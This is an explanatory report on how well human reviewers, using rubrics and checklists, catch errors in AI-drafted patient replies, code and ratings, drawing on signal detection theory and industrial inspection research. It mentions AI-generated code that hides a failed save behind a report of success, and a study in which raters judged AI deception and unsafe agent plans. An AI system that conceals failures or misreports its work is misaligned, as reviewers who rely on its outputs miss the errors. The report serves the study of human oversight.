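# Why rubrics and checklists fail to make human reviewers of AI output catch errors

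## What does a reviewer of AI output do, and what counts as a miss?

A human reviewer checks what an AI system has produced, such as a letter, a piece of code or a medical reading. Some reviewers check the output just before somebody uses it and can stop it from being used. Others score output that nobody will use, so that developers can measure the system or train it further. Both kinds of reviewer usually work from a checklist or rubric that describes a good output. Testing whether these aids make reviewers notice errors requires a few fairly exact terms.

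### Reviewers and graders

A *reviewer* is a person who checks AI output before use and can approve, correct or reject it. For example, most American health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and in some, a language model (an AI system that generates text) now drafts the reply for a clinician to review. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clinician sees the draft below the patient's message and either uses it, with or without edits, or writes a reply from scratch. Suppose the draft wrongly tells a patient who takes a blood thinner that ibuprofen is fine for a sore knee. The clinician catches the error if they remove that sentence, and misses it if they send the reply with the sentence still in it, even if they edited other parts of the draft.

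Unused drafts are harder to interpret. A draft may go unused because it is wrong, because it is long-winded, or because the message needed no answer, so a log of discarded drafts is a poor record of caught errors. In three live deployments that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used between 12% and about 36% of the drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system used 19.4%. The software there wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply.

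A software developer who accepts or refuses code from an AI coding tool is also a reviewer. According to *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, such code often compiles, passes its tests and returns a value, but when something fails underneath, it keeps running in a degraded state that the output doesn't reveal. For example, a function that saves a payment record might lose its database connection, suppress the resulting error and report success. A developer who checks only that the code compiles and passes its tests can accept it. *AIRA* describes such hidden failures as a pattern that engineers notice in practice, which doesn't establish how often developers overlook them.

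A *grader* is a person who scores AI outputs so that a system can be measured or trained. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) assessed 201 AI replies to real patient messages in primary care against a written framework for medical communication, to learn when and how often the replies met its goals. A grader takes a reply, reads one standard (say, that the reply should tell the patient when to seek urgent care), looks for the relevant passage and records a score. If the grader credits a reply that gives the wrong advice, the mistake makes the system's score less accurate, but no patient is harmed by that reply.

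### Checklists and rubrics

A *checklist* is a list of things to do or look at, each ticked off when done. In *Human Factors and Ergonomics Audits*, a handbook chapter on inspection, Drury and Dempsey describe most checklists as memory aids for well-practised tasks. The entries are short commands. A pilot's checklist, for example, includes an instruction to switch both magnetos on, and its designers assume that the pilot knows where the switches are, which way they move and why the step matters. Ticking off each item also marks the user's place after an interruption. A checklist can therefore be expected to keep a competent person from leaving out a step.

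A *rubric* is a written set of standards for judging or scoring an output, and a *rubric item* is one entry in it. In education, where most of the writing on rubrics comes from, *Assessment Tools* distinguishes checklists, whose entries are either met or unmet, from rubrics, which are scoring guides that cover several dimensions of quality. A full rubric also describes performance at each level, so that the standard is explicit and two graders who read the same essay have some chance of giving it the same mark.

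A rubric whose items allow only yes or no looks much like a checklist on paper, but the reader still has to do something different. "Open the patient's medication list" is an action, and the clinician knows whether it has been done. "The reply contains no unsafe advice" is a judgement about the whole text. Neither item identifies the ibuprofen sentence, and a clinician can sincerely tick the second with that sentence still in place.

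### Counting catches and misses

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs, 20 of which contain an error, and flags 42 outputs. Twelve of the flagged outputs contain an error and 30 do not.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output contains an error | 12 catches | 8 misses | 20 |
| Output is sound | 30 false alarms | 950 correct passes | 980 |
| Total | 42 | 958 | 1,000 |

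The *base rate*, also called prevalence, is the share of reviewed outputs that contain an error, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The *catch rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, 12 of 20, or 60%. The *miss rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer passes, 8 of 20, or 40%. The catch rate and miss rate always add up to 100%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags, 30 of 980, or about 3%.

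Only 29% of this reviewer's flags are correct, even with a false alarm rate of 3%, because outputs without errors far outnumber outputs with them. When errors are this rare, most flags would be wrong even for a fairly skilled reviewer.

Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 outputs that the reviewer classed correctly, is 96.2% (12 catches plus 950 correct passes). A colleague who approves everything without reading it would score higher, at 98%, because 980 of the outputs are sound, but would have a miss rate of 100%. When errors are rare, accuracy almost entirely measures how a reviewer treats sound work, so a reviewer can have high accuracy with any miss rate.

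The base rate of errors depends on the system, the task and what counts as an error. In one simulated oncology study that Hu and colleagues summarise, physicians judged that about 7% of drafts from GPT-4, a 2023 model, carried a risk of severe harm or death. The figure would have been higher if they had counted every omission or awkward phrase. Anyone who quotes a miss rate therefore has to say which errors it covers.

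### Flagging more and seeing better

A reviewer can raise the catch rate by flagging more outputs. Someone who flags 60% of outputs at random will, on average, catch 12 of the 20 faulty ones, the same as the reviewer in the table, and wrongly flag 588 sound ones. Psychologists tell these two reviewers apart using signal detection theory, a framework from the 1950s for decisions made on uncertain evidence.

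The theory assumes that every output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty outputs usually raise more suspicion than sound ones, and the levels of suspicion in each group form a bell curve. The curves overlap because some sound outputs look odd and some faulty ones look fine. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations, on the usual assumption that both curves are equally wide. The *decision threshold* is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer flags an output. A higher threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more misses.

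Nobody can observe the curves directly, but the two rates are enough to work out the distance:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1 because 84% of the curve lies below one standard deviation above its mean. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for the measures and methods for computing them. For the reviewer in the table, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.031) is −1.87, so d′ is about 2.1. The threshold's position, c, is minus half the sum of those two z values, or 0.81. A c of zero would put the threshold midway between the peaks, and a positive value means the reviewer leans towards passing.

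With d′ held fixed, one can calculate what happens when the reviewer changes nothing except the willingness to flag.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 12 | 30 | 96.2% | 2.1 |
| Same reviewer, lower threshold | 16 | 98 | 89.8% | 2.1 |
| Sharper reviewer | 16 | 30 | 96.6% | 2.7 |
| Flags 60% at random | 12 | 588 | 40.4% | 0 |

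Lowering the threshold produces four more catches and 68 more false alarms. That may well be justified, provided each miss does more than 17 times the harm of a false alarm. But it does not make the reviewer any better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. The sharper reviewer reaches 16 catches without the extra false alarms, which is possible only with a higher d′.

Real data show both patterns. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), human observers caught 84.7% of the AI-made portraits and recognised 85.7% of the real photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI-made portraits but also labelled 68% of the real photographs as AI. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.1 for the people and 1.3 for the model. The strongest models in the same comparison were more sensitive than young adults, with d′ as high as 3.4.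 *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an improvement in sensitivity. Analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 after training, while their threshold moved by a small and statistically insignificant amount. This suggests that they didn't simply learn to answer "AI" more often, which was possible because the training session used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones.

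Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, by falling when reviewers are no worse at spotting errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models, with no people involved, approve or reject restaurant recommendations that another AI system had supposedly made. Some recommendations came with a long account of the checks behind them. When the evidence had no label naming the restaurant it concerned, the models' accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 as the accounts grew more elaborate. Their catch rate stayed at 99% or more, and d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7. Accuracy fell because they became more inclined to reject, and wrongly rejected 60% of the sound recommendations, up from 39%.

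The catch rate alone can also mislead, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* for laboratory studies of sustained attention. If a person catches fewer targets late in a session, either they have become worse at telling targets from non-targets or they now need stronger evidence before reporting one. False alarms rise in the first case and fall in the second. But if the false alarm rate was close to zero at the start, it has no room to fall, and the two explanations can't be told apart. Many reviewers who approve nearly everything start with a false alarm rate that low.

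Inspection researchers divide the work into two main stages. *Search* is looking through the item until something suspicious turns up, and *decision* is judging whether it is really a defect. Drury and Dempsey call these the most error-prone parts of inspection. They treat signal detection theory as a model of decision and object to applying it to the whole job, because that combines errors a person never saw with errors a person saw and excused. A single d′ is still a fair summary of a reviewer's results, but it doesn't show which stage went wrong.

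### Why researchers plant errors

In ordinary work nobody can fill in the table. A manager sees 42 flags and 958 passes. Following up the flags will show that 12 were right and 30 wrong, but the eight misses look like the other passed outputs. To find them, a second reader would have to go through about 120 passed outputs for each miss, and would still miss some errors. Agreement between readers does not show that they caught every error either. In the study by Chen and colleagues, two people used a rubric to sort 103 of the overseers' stated reasons into categories, and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That is good evidence that they applied the rubric in the same way, but both could have overlooked the same thing.

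Measuring how many errors a reviewer catches requires testing the reviewer, because comparing AI output with a reference answer only grades the output. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that compares AI-generated replies with real responses, in a study that covered 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. Such a tool can grade the drafts at scale, but it can't show how many of the faulty ones a physician would have stopped.

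The usual answer is the *planted error*, which an experimenter inserts on purpose. The experimenter then knows which outputs are faulty and can count catches and misses. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) is a clear example, though its reviewer was an AI model. The drafts gave financial figures for three companies, the correct values came from official filings, and the experimenters planted errors in 25 drafts for each condition. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's statement at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. Because the correct values were known, the misses with fewer lookups can be traced to lines the reviewer had no chance to check, which is a failure of search.

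Planting errors also gives researchers enough of them to estimate a catch rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. If 2% of outputs naturally contain errors, a study would need 5,000 outputs to include 100 faulty ones without planting any.

Planted errors show only how well reviewers detect similar errors, and detection depends a good deal on the size of the error. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. The same experiment shows why a study has to define a catch in advance. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% where it was correct, so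 many who disagreed with a bad rating left their own unchanged. In this report, a reviewer catches an error by flagging the output, whether or not anyone then corrects it.

Planting errors in a test also usually makes them more common than in daily work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Even the very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. That 30% error rate is fifteen times the 2% in the table above. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a test with this many planted errors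 may make reviewers look better than they are in daily work.

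## How many errors do people miss when they check AI output?

In studies where researchers know which AI outputs are wrong, reviewers usually miss more than half of the wrong ones. Physicians, programmers and people with teaching experience have all done so, even with a written standard and a warning that the AI could be wrong. Only a handful of such studies exist so far, most have a few dozen participants, and they count misses in different ways.

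### Drafted replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues asked 20 physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians could revise a draft before sending it. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, so one unusually hard item doesn't explain the average.

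Some of the physicians who missed an error had still edited the draft. According to epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, which is seven to nine physicians per error. Since 13 to 15 physicians missed each error, at least four must have changed something else in the reply and left the error in. A health system that assumes edited drafts have been checked would therefore overestimate how many errors its clinicians catch. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

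Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that these physicians caught omissions about as often as outright errors, even though an omission leaves no suspicious sentence on the page. AI reviewers were worse at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues had language models score a sound and a flawed version of each clinical note. The models scored the flawed version lower 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, and 50% is chance. Four planted errors are too few to show that people don't share this weakness. It would matter if people did share it, because omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite.

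### Ratings of teaching videos

The 12 experts who checked AI ratings in *EduPanel* had their own scores to compare with the AI's. They first watched 12 teaching videos and scored each one on ten rubric items, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing any AI output. Then they saw the AI's score and reasons for every item and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, not copy them.

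If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1 and a strong bias towards passing ratings (c = 0.72). The experts' full agreement ratings held somewhat more information than the count of catches. When a planted error and a correct rating were picked at random, the experts agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time. So some of the missed errors made an expert hesitate but not object.

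Few experts changed their own scores after seeing a planted error, which was often the right response in this design because an expert whose blind score was sound had no reason to revise it. When experts did revise a score on one of these items, they moved it towards the planted error 17% of the time. The 44% therefore measures how often experts objected to bad AI ratings, and is little guide to how many bad ratings would have influenced their own scores. The AI's unaltered ratings seem to have helped the experts, whose average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw those ratings, though no comparison group reviewed their scores a second time without the AI.

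The experts in the study also missed an error that nobody had planted. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in a stage called prophase I, when it happens before the division starts. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the blind round. Factual accuracy was one of the ten items on their rubric, but checking it required knowledge of biology that the rubric didn't contain, and one expert remarked that they didn't know enough to judge.

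That case also suggests that 44% is a generous estimate. The researchers dropped any planted error that a viewer could not verify from the video, which would have ruled out an error like the one about meiosis. A single researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which is a weakness, but the 77% figure hardly changed when the researchers rebuilt the reference from the experts' blind scores alone.

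### Where programmers lost the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what reviewers did before they missed an error, as well as how often they caught one. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing over their work. Participants could reopen the full list of requirements at any time. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

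In one task, the agent's code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A participant who entered one charge and an equal refund, though, would see that the balance wasn't zero.

The study produced 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect. Most participants did some checking of their own, and the failures to catch the defect came after that step.

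| What the participant did | Attempts | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 | 92% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. They recognized 32 of the 71, or 45%, including some they did not fix.

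In 34 of the 43 attempts that ended with the defect still in the code, the participant never had evidence of it. In six of those 34, the participant relied on the required checks alone. In 23, they made only generic checks, such as running the existing example again or asking the agent to check its own work, and in five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In five other attempts, the participant had the evidence on screen but didn't see what it meant, and in the remaining four they recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it. In inspection researchers' terms, failures of search (34) outnumbered failures of decision (five) by about seven to one.

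The written requirements did not prevent this, because a requirement such as "account for refunds" still leaves the reader to think of an input that would make the code fail. In one task, the code was required to ignore capital letters. One participant who succeeded noticed that the supplied example never tested this and wrote a test for it. Another participant ran the test cases and the required checks, saw both pass, and assumed that the solution was correct.

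Participants had little sense of which attempts had gone wrong. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had succeeded. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they did not, although someone who finds a defect also has to spend time repairing it. Participants with more Python skill also did better, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

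The share fixed also ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task, a much wider gap than the one between beginners and advanced programmers. Because there were only six tasks, the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

After three tasks the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants checked about as often in both rounds (92% of attempts, then 91%). In the second round they more often recognised a defect when their checks had produced evidence of it. Their checks also seemed better aimed, though that improvement could be chance. Everyone received the feedback, so practice might explain some of the gain. Seeing a visible failure seems to have had a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that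 came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### Automation bias and fluent text

A reviewer may miss an error because it is hard to find, no matter who made it. Another cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in software that advises clinicians. In a mammogram experiment described in the review, even very experienced radiologists did badly when the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong. The least experienced did far worse, rating 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right.

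Language models may make the problem worse because their prose contains few signs of error. When people write about something they half understand, they often use vague phrases or misuse terms. A language model can write a false sentence in the same grammar and tone as the true ones around it. For example, a draft might tell a patient who takes a blood thinner that ibuprofen is fine for a sore knee. The advice reads well, and the evidence that it is wrong is in the patient's medication list, not in the draft. A reviewer who only looks for odd wording in the draft has no reason to open that list.

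This is a reasonable account, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent wording increases automation bias. Fluent wording also isn't necessary for the bias, since many of the radiologists followed a suggested category on a standard scale that came with no persuasive text.

A good test for automation bias compares people who have the machine's help with people who don't, on the same material. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by an AI system and deciding whether a plan for a robot or other agent was unsafe. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale, in random order and without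 the model's confidence. A third group worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had drawn up, with many of the answers already filled in. The majority answer among the three raters on a question counted as the human answer.

The researchers then split the questions according to whether the same model, answering alone, had been right or wrong.

| Questions | Raters alone | With the model's help |
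|---|---|---|
| *Candidate answers from Sonnet* | | |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% correct | 20.6% correct |
| Sonnet right | 76% correct | 84% correct |
| All | 62.5% correct | 61.7% correct |
| *Subtasks from Gemini* | | |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% correct | 21.8% correct |
| Gemini right | 78% correct | 89% correct |
| All | 62.5% correct | 64.5% correct |

With Gemini's subtasks, the raters' overall accuracy rose by two points, but they did much worse on the questions Gemini got wrong. They gained about 290 right answers where Gemini was right and lost about 210 where it was wrong. With Sonnet's candidate answers, they gained about 190 and lost about 220, a small net loss.

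The subtasks resemble a checklist that arrives mostly filled in. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater to answer. Breaking the job into parts was supposed to bring in human judgement where the model's confidence was low, but most raters ended up reviewing the model's answers.

Two features of the study limit what it shows about automation bias. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that raters were assigned to them at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Also, "wrong" in the table describes the answer the model gave on its own, which was not always the advice raters saw. The study therefore shows only that people who had the model's help made mistakes more like the model's.

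When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer on the deception questions, and 16% did on a set of questions about emotional intelligence. Picking at random from the three candidates would have done better. The raters could not see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. They seem to have been drawn to the wrong answer by the same features that led Sonnet to rank it first, or by the rationale Sonnet wrote for it.

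Raters working alone correctly identified 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, the highest catch rate in any of these studies. With help, they identified 81.2% in one condition and 84.9% in the other, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. Both changes would be expected if the raters had become more willing to pass plans.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

If reviewers accept an AI's answer instead of checking it, an obvious remedy is to make them commit to their own answer first. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing. The hope is that reviewers who have already examined the evidence will treat the AI's answer as a second opinion and notice when it conflicts with their own. Shi and colleagues list forcing among the approaches that worked better than plain explanations in earlier research.

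*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how well people detect errors in AI advice. The researchers describe the 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classed 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system that had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set the advice themselves and made it less accurate with each block of ten sounds, from 90% correct to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half of the participants saw the advice before they heard each sound. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

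Answering before seeing the advice did not help. Over the whole session, the two groups performed about equally well. In the last block, where all the advice was wrong, participants who answered first got 52% of the sounds right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Because there were only two possible answers, each right answer in that block was also a caught error. The group that answered first therefore missed 48% of the errors, about as many as they would have missed by guessing.

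The participants' first answers about heart murmurs, given before any advice, were about as accurate at the end of the session as at the beginning. But their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a system they believed to be 96% accurate began to doubt themselves. If they are right, a reviewer can check the output, reach the right answer and then abandon it. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

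The trial is better evidence that forcing failed to help than that it did harm. The harm appears only in one block of ten sounds, where the researchers had also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that the system was broken. Participants may have reacted to the mismatch as well as to the advice. A longer trial, or a system that failed less completely, might give a different result. But the experts in *EduPanel* also recorded their own scores before they saw the AI's, and they still let most of the planted errors pass.

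The heart-sound participants didn't always follow the system's advice. In the first block, the advice was 90% accurate but they got only 81% of the sounds right, so they must have overruled some good advice. In the two middle blocks, they did better than the system but worse than people listening without advice. Reviewers who sometimes override a system may therefore still do so at the wrong times.

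### Does the "AI" label matter?

People might defer to AI in particular, or to any earlier judgement. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) separated these possibilities by changing only the stated source of a mark. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise that had supposedly been marked at 5 out of 10, and randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or an algorithm. The mark was always wrong. It was either too harsh, for a student who had four of five answers right and deserved 8, or too lenient, for a student who had only one right and deserved 2.

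A list beside the exercise labelled each of the five answers correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting, without finding any mistakes themselves. This list should have made the errors obvious if any checklist could.

The teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark when the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, and 1.6 points away when it was attributed to an algorithm. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% increase, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points, but the plain difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, the supposed source made no statistically detectable difference. These figures can't be converted into catch rates because they measure distance from a fair mark, and a teacher who moves a 5 to a 7 has noticed a problem but only partly corrected it.

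The label effect is real but modest compared with the gap that remained without it. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been three points off, and teachers on average closed only about half of that gap even when they believed a colleague had set the mark. Reluctance to overrule an existing mark may account for much of this. Some teachers may also have disagreed that four right answers out of five deserve exactly 8. The experiment had no group that graded without a suggested mark.

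Goulas and colleagues suggest that harsh marks from an algorithm are left unchanged more often because of its perceived ability and responsibility, which explain more than half of the effect in their analysis. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the algorithm less favourably than the human colleague in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, and may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit their choice. The direction of the effect has some support from *EduPanel*, in which experts caught 51% of planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too severe. Perhaps a severe mark looks like the product of careful checking, though neither study tested this.

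### Comparing the studies

The catch rates come from different jobs and are defined differently, so only their rough sizes can be compared. The teachers' experiment is not in the table because it has no catch rate.

| Study | Reviewers | How much of the material was faulty | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | about 33% |
| *EduPanel* | 12 experts | 34 of 120 ratings altered | 44% |
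| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users | 4 of 6 tasks, 2 of them silently | 45% of silent defects |
| Shi and colleagues, raters alone | paid online raters | about 35% of questions | 37% |
| Shi and colleagues, with candidate answers | paid online raters | about 35% of questions | 21% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 48 physicians and students | all 10 recommendations | 58% |

Planted errors could be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers need errors that are beyond dispute, and tend to choose ones that participants can verify with the material provided. Natural errors aren't limited to those, and they cluster where the work is difficult. The data from Shi and colleagues show this, because the errors there are the models' own. Raters working alone correctly answered 76% of the questions Sonnet got right and 37% of those it got wrong. The questions the model gets wrong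 are generally hard for people too, so a reviewer's general competence at a task overstates how well they will catch the AI's mistakes in it.

But researchers can also make planted errors harder to catch than most real ones. Dissanayake and colleagues chose defects that would pass the automatic checks, whereas many faults in AI-written code cause visible failures, which participants in the study readily noticed. The system in the heart-sound trial failed more completely than a working product is likely to. Nobody has yet compared how often the same reviewers catch planted and natural errors from one AI system. That comparison would settle how far catch rates for planted errors differ from those for natural ones.

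Errors were also far more common in all these studies than in the example with a 2% base rate. The lowest share in the table is 22% (4 of 18 drafts). People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so reviewers who see a faulty output once or twice a week probably miss more of them than these rates suggest.

The low stakes, by contrast, may have made participants miss more errors than they would at work. No patient would take the wrong medicine and no member would receive the wrong bill. Raters on the platform that Shi and colleagues used received $15 for about an hour, and each teacher's completed survey earned a charity €0.50. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. But in the same researchers' interviews with 12 regular users of AI, people said that they check important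 work more closely and that they stop checking when they are in a hurry. A clinician with a full inbox may be in both situations at once. Low stakes are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, since industrial inspectors miss real defects too.

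## Why do inspectors with a written standard still miss defects?

Like a reviewer of AI output, an industrial inspector compares an item with a standard and decides whether to let it through. Researchers have studied industrial inspection since the early twentieth century and have consistently found that inspectors make a lot of mistakes. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* puts the error rate for most inspection tasks at 20% to 30%, citing a 1975 work by Drury and Fox. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks come near one error in 1,000. Misses are much more common than false alarms. A clearer standard can prevent only some misses, because it mainly helps inspectors judge a flaw they have already found.

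### The five stages of inspection

Colin Drury, a human factors researcher at the University at Buffalo, divides inspection into five stages. The table uses the version in Drury and Dempsey, and its last column applies each stage to a clinician checking an AI-drafted reply to a patient.

| Stage | What has to happen | What can go wrong | Example with a drafted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | The inspector has working equipment, training and a sound procedure | Wrong or badly calibrated equipment, too little knowledge | The clinician has no access to the medication list |
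| Present | The inspector and the item come together | The wrong item arrives, or arrives damaged | The software opens another patient's record |
| Search | The inspector locates everything that might be a defect | The inspector overlooks something, or forgets it before judging it | The clinician skims past the sentence about ibuprofen |
| Decision | The inspector measures each suspicious feature against the standard | The inspector measures or classifies it wrongly | The clinician notices the sentence but thinks a few tablets will do no harm |
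| Respond | The inspector acts on the decision | The inspector passes an item they meant to reject, or the reverse | The clinician means to delete the sentence and forgets |

Search and decision cause the most misses, but the other stages cause some too. Aircraft inspectors who wait until the end of a job to write everything up can forget some of the defects they found. Poor procedures also contribute. The Flight Safety Foundation's *U.K. CAA Cites Inadequately Defined Inspection Procedures For Human Errors* (1995) reports that the UK Civil Aviation Authority observed qualified aircraft inspectors for six days under controlled conditions and blamed inadequately defined procedures for errors.

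A written standard mainly helps inspectors decide whether something they have seen counts as a defect. PharmTech (2010), a trade magazine for drug manufacturers, describes a group of inspectors who checked vials using their own judgement instead of a written standard. When one of them mentioned seeing more spots than usual, the others began to see more too, and eventually they were rejecting over 20% of the vials. Their supervisors couldn't see some of the spots even when an inspector pointed to them. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a standard could have helped. A rule about the smallest spot that counts would have kept the inspectors' threshold for rejecting vials steady, though it would not have helped an inspector notice a spot they had missed.

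### How much a perfect standard can add

An inspector has to find a defect before judging it, so the catch rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(catch) = P(found) × P(judged a defect once found)

Suppose inspectors find half of all defects and correctly judge 80% of the ones they find.

| | Found | Judged a defect once found | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 80% | 40% |
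| Perfect decisions | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Better search | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Even a perfect standard, perfectly applied, raises the catch rate only from 40% to 50%, because the inspectors never see the other half of the defects. Better search raises it to 64% with the same standard. The comparison slightly favors search, which improves by 30 points in the table while decisions improve by 20. But from this starting position, each extra point of search still adds 0.8 points to the catch rate, compared with 0.5 for each extra point of correct decisions.

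Better searching and better decisions strengthen each other. Once inspectors find 80% of defects, perfect decisions add 16 percentage points to the catch rate instead of 10. Inspectors who search more closely also find more harmless marks, and they need a good standard to dismiss them.

The formula is true by definition, so it doesn't show how many defects inspectors find. Drury and Dempsey report that inspectors locate only about 50% of defects in visual inspection, based on two studies that Drury co-wrote. A fuller version of the model that also accounts for inspection speed has predicted results well in other settings, including airport baggage screening. See and colleagues report a correlation above 0.8 between its predictions and the observed catches and false alarms in all but one case across 11 data sets. That supports the two-stage account, but the 50% figure depends on which defects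 the inspectors were looking for.

Some written documents affect search as well as decisions. Drury and Dempsey describe *procedural search*, in which the inspector works through a list of places to examine. For example, a light-aircraft pilot's preflight list includes the fuel, so the pilot drains a little from a low point in the fuel line and looks for drops of water. The pilot knows where to look from the list and what contaminated fuel looks like from training. A list of places can therefore improve search in a way that a list of standards can't.

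### Twelve inspectors and a Boeing 737

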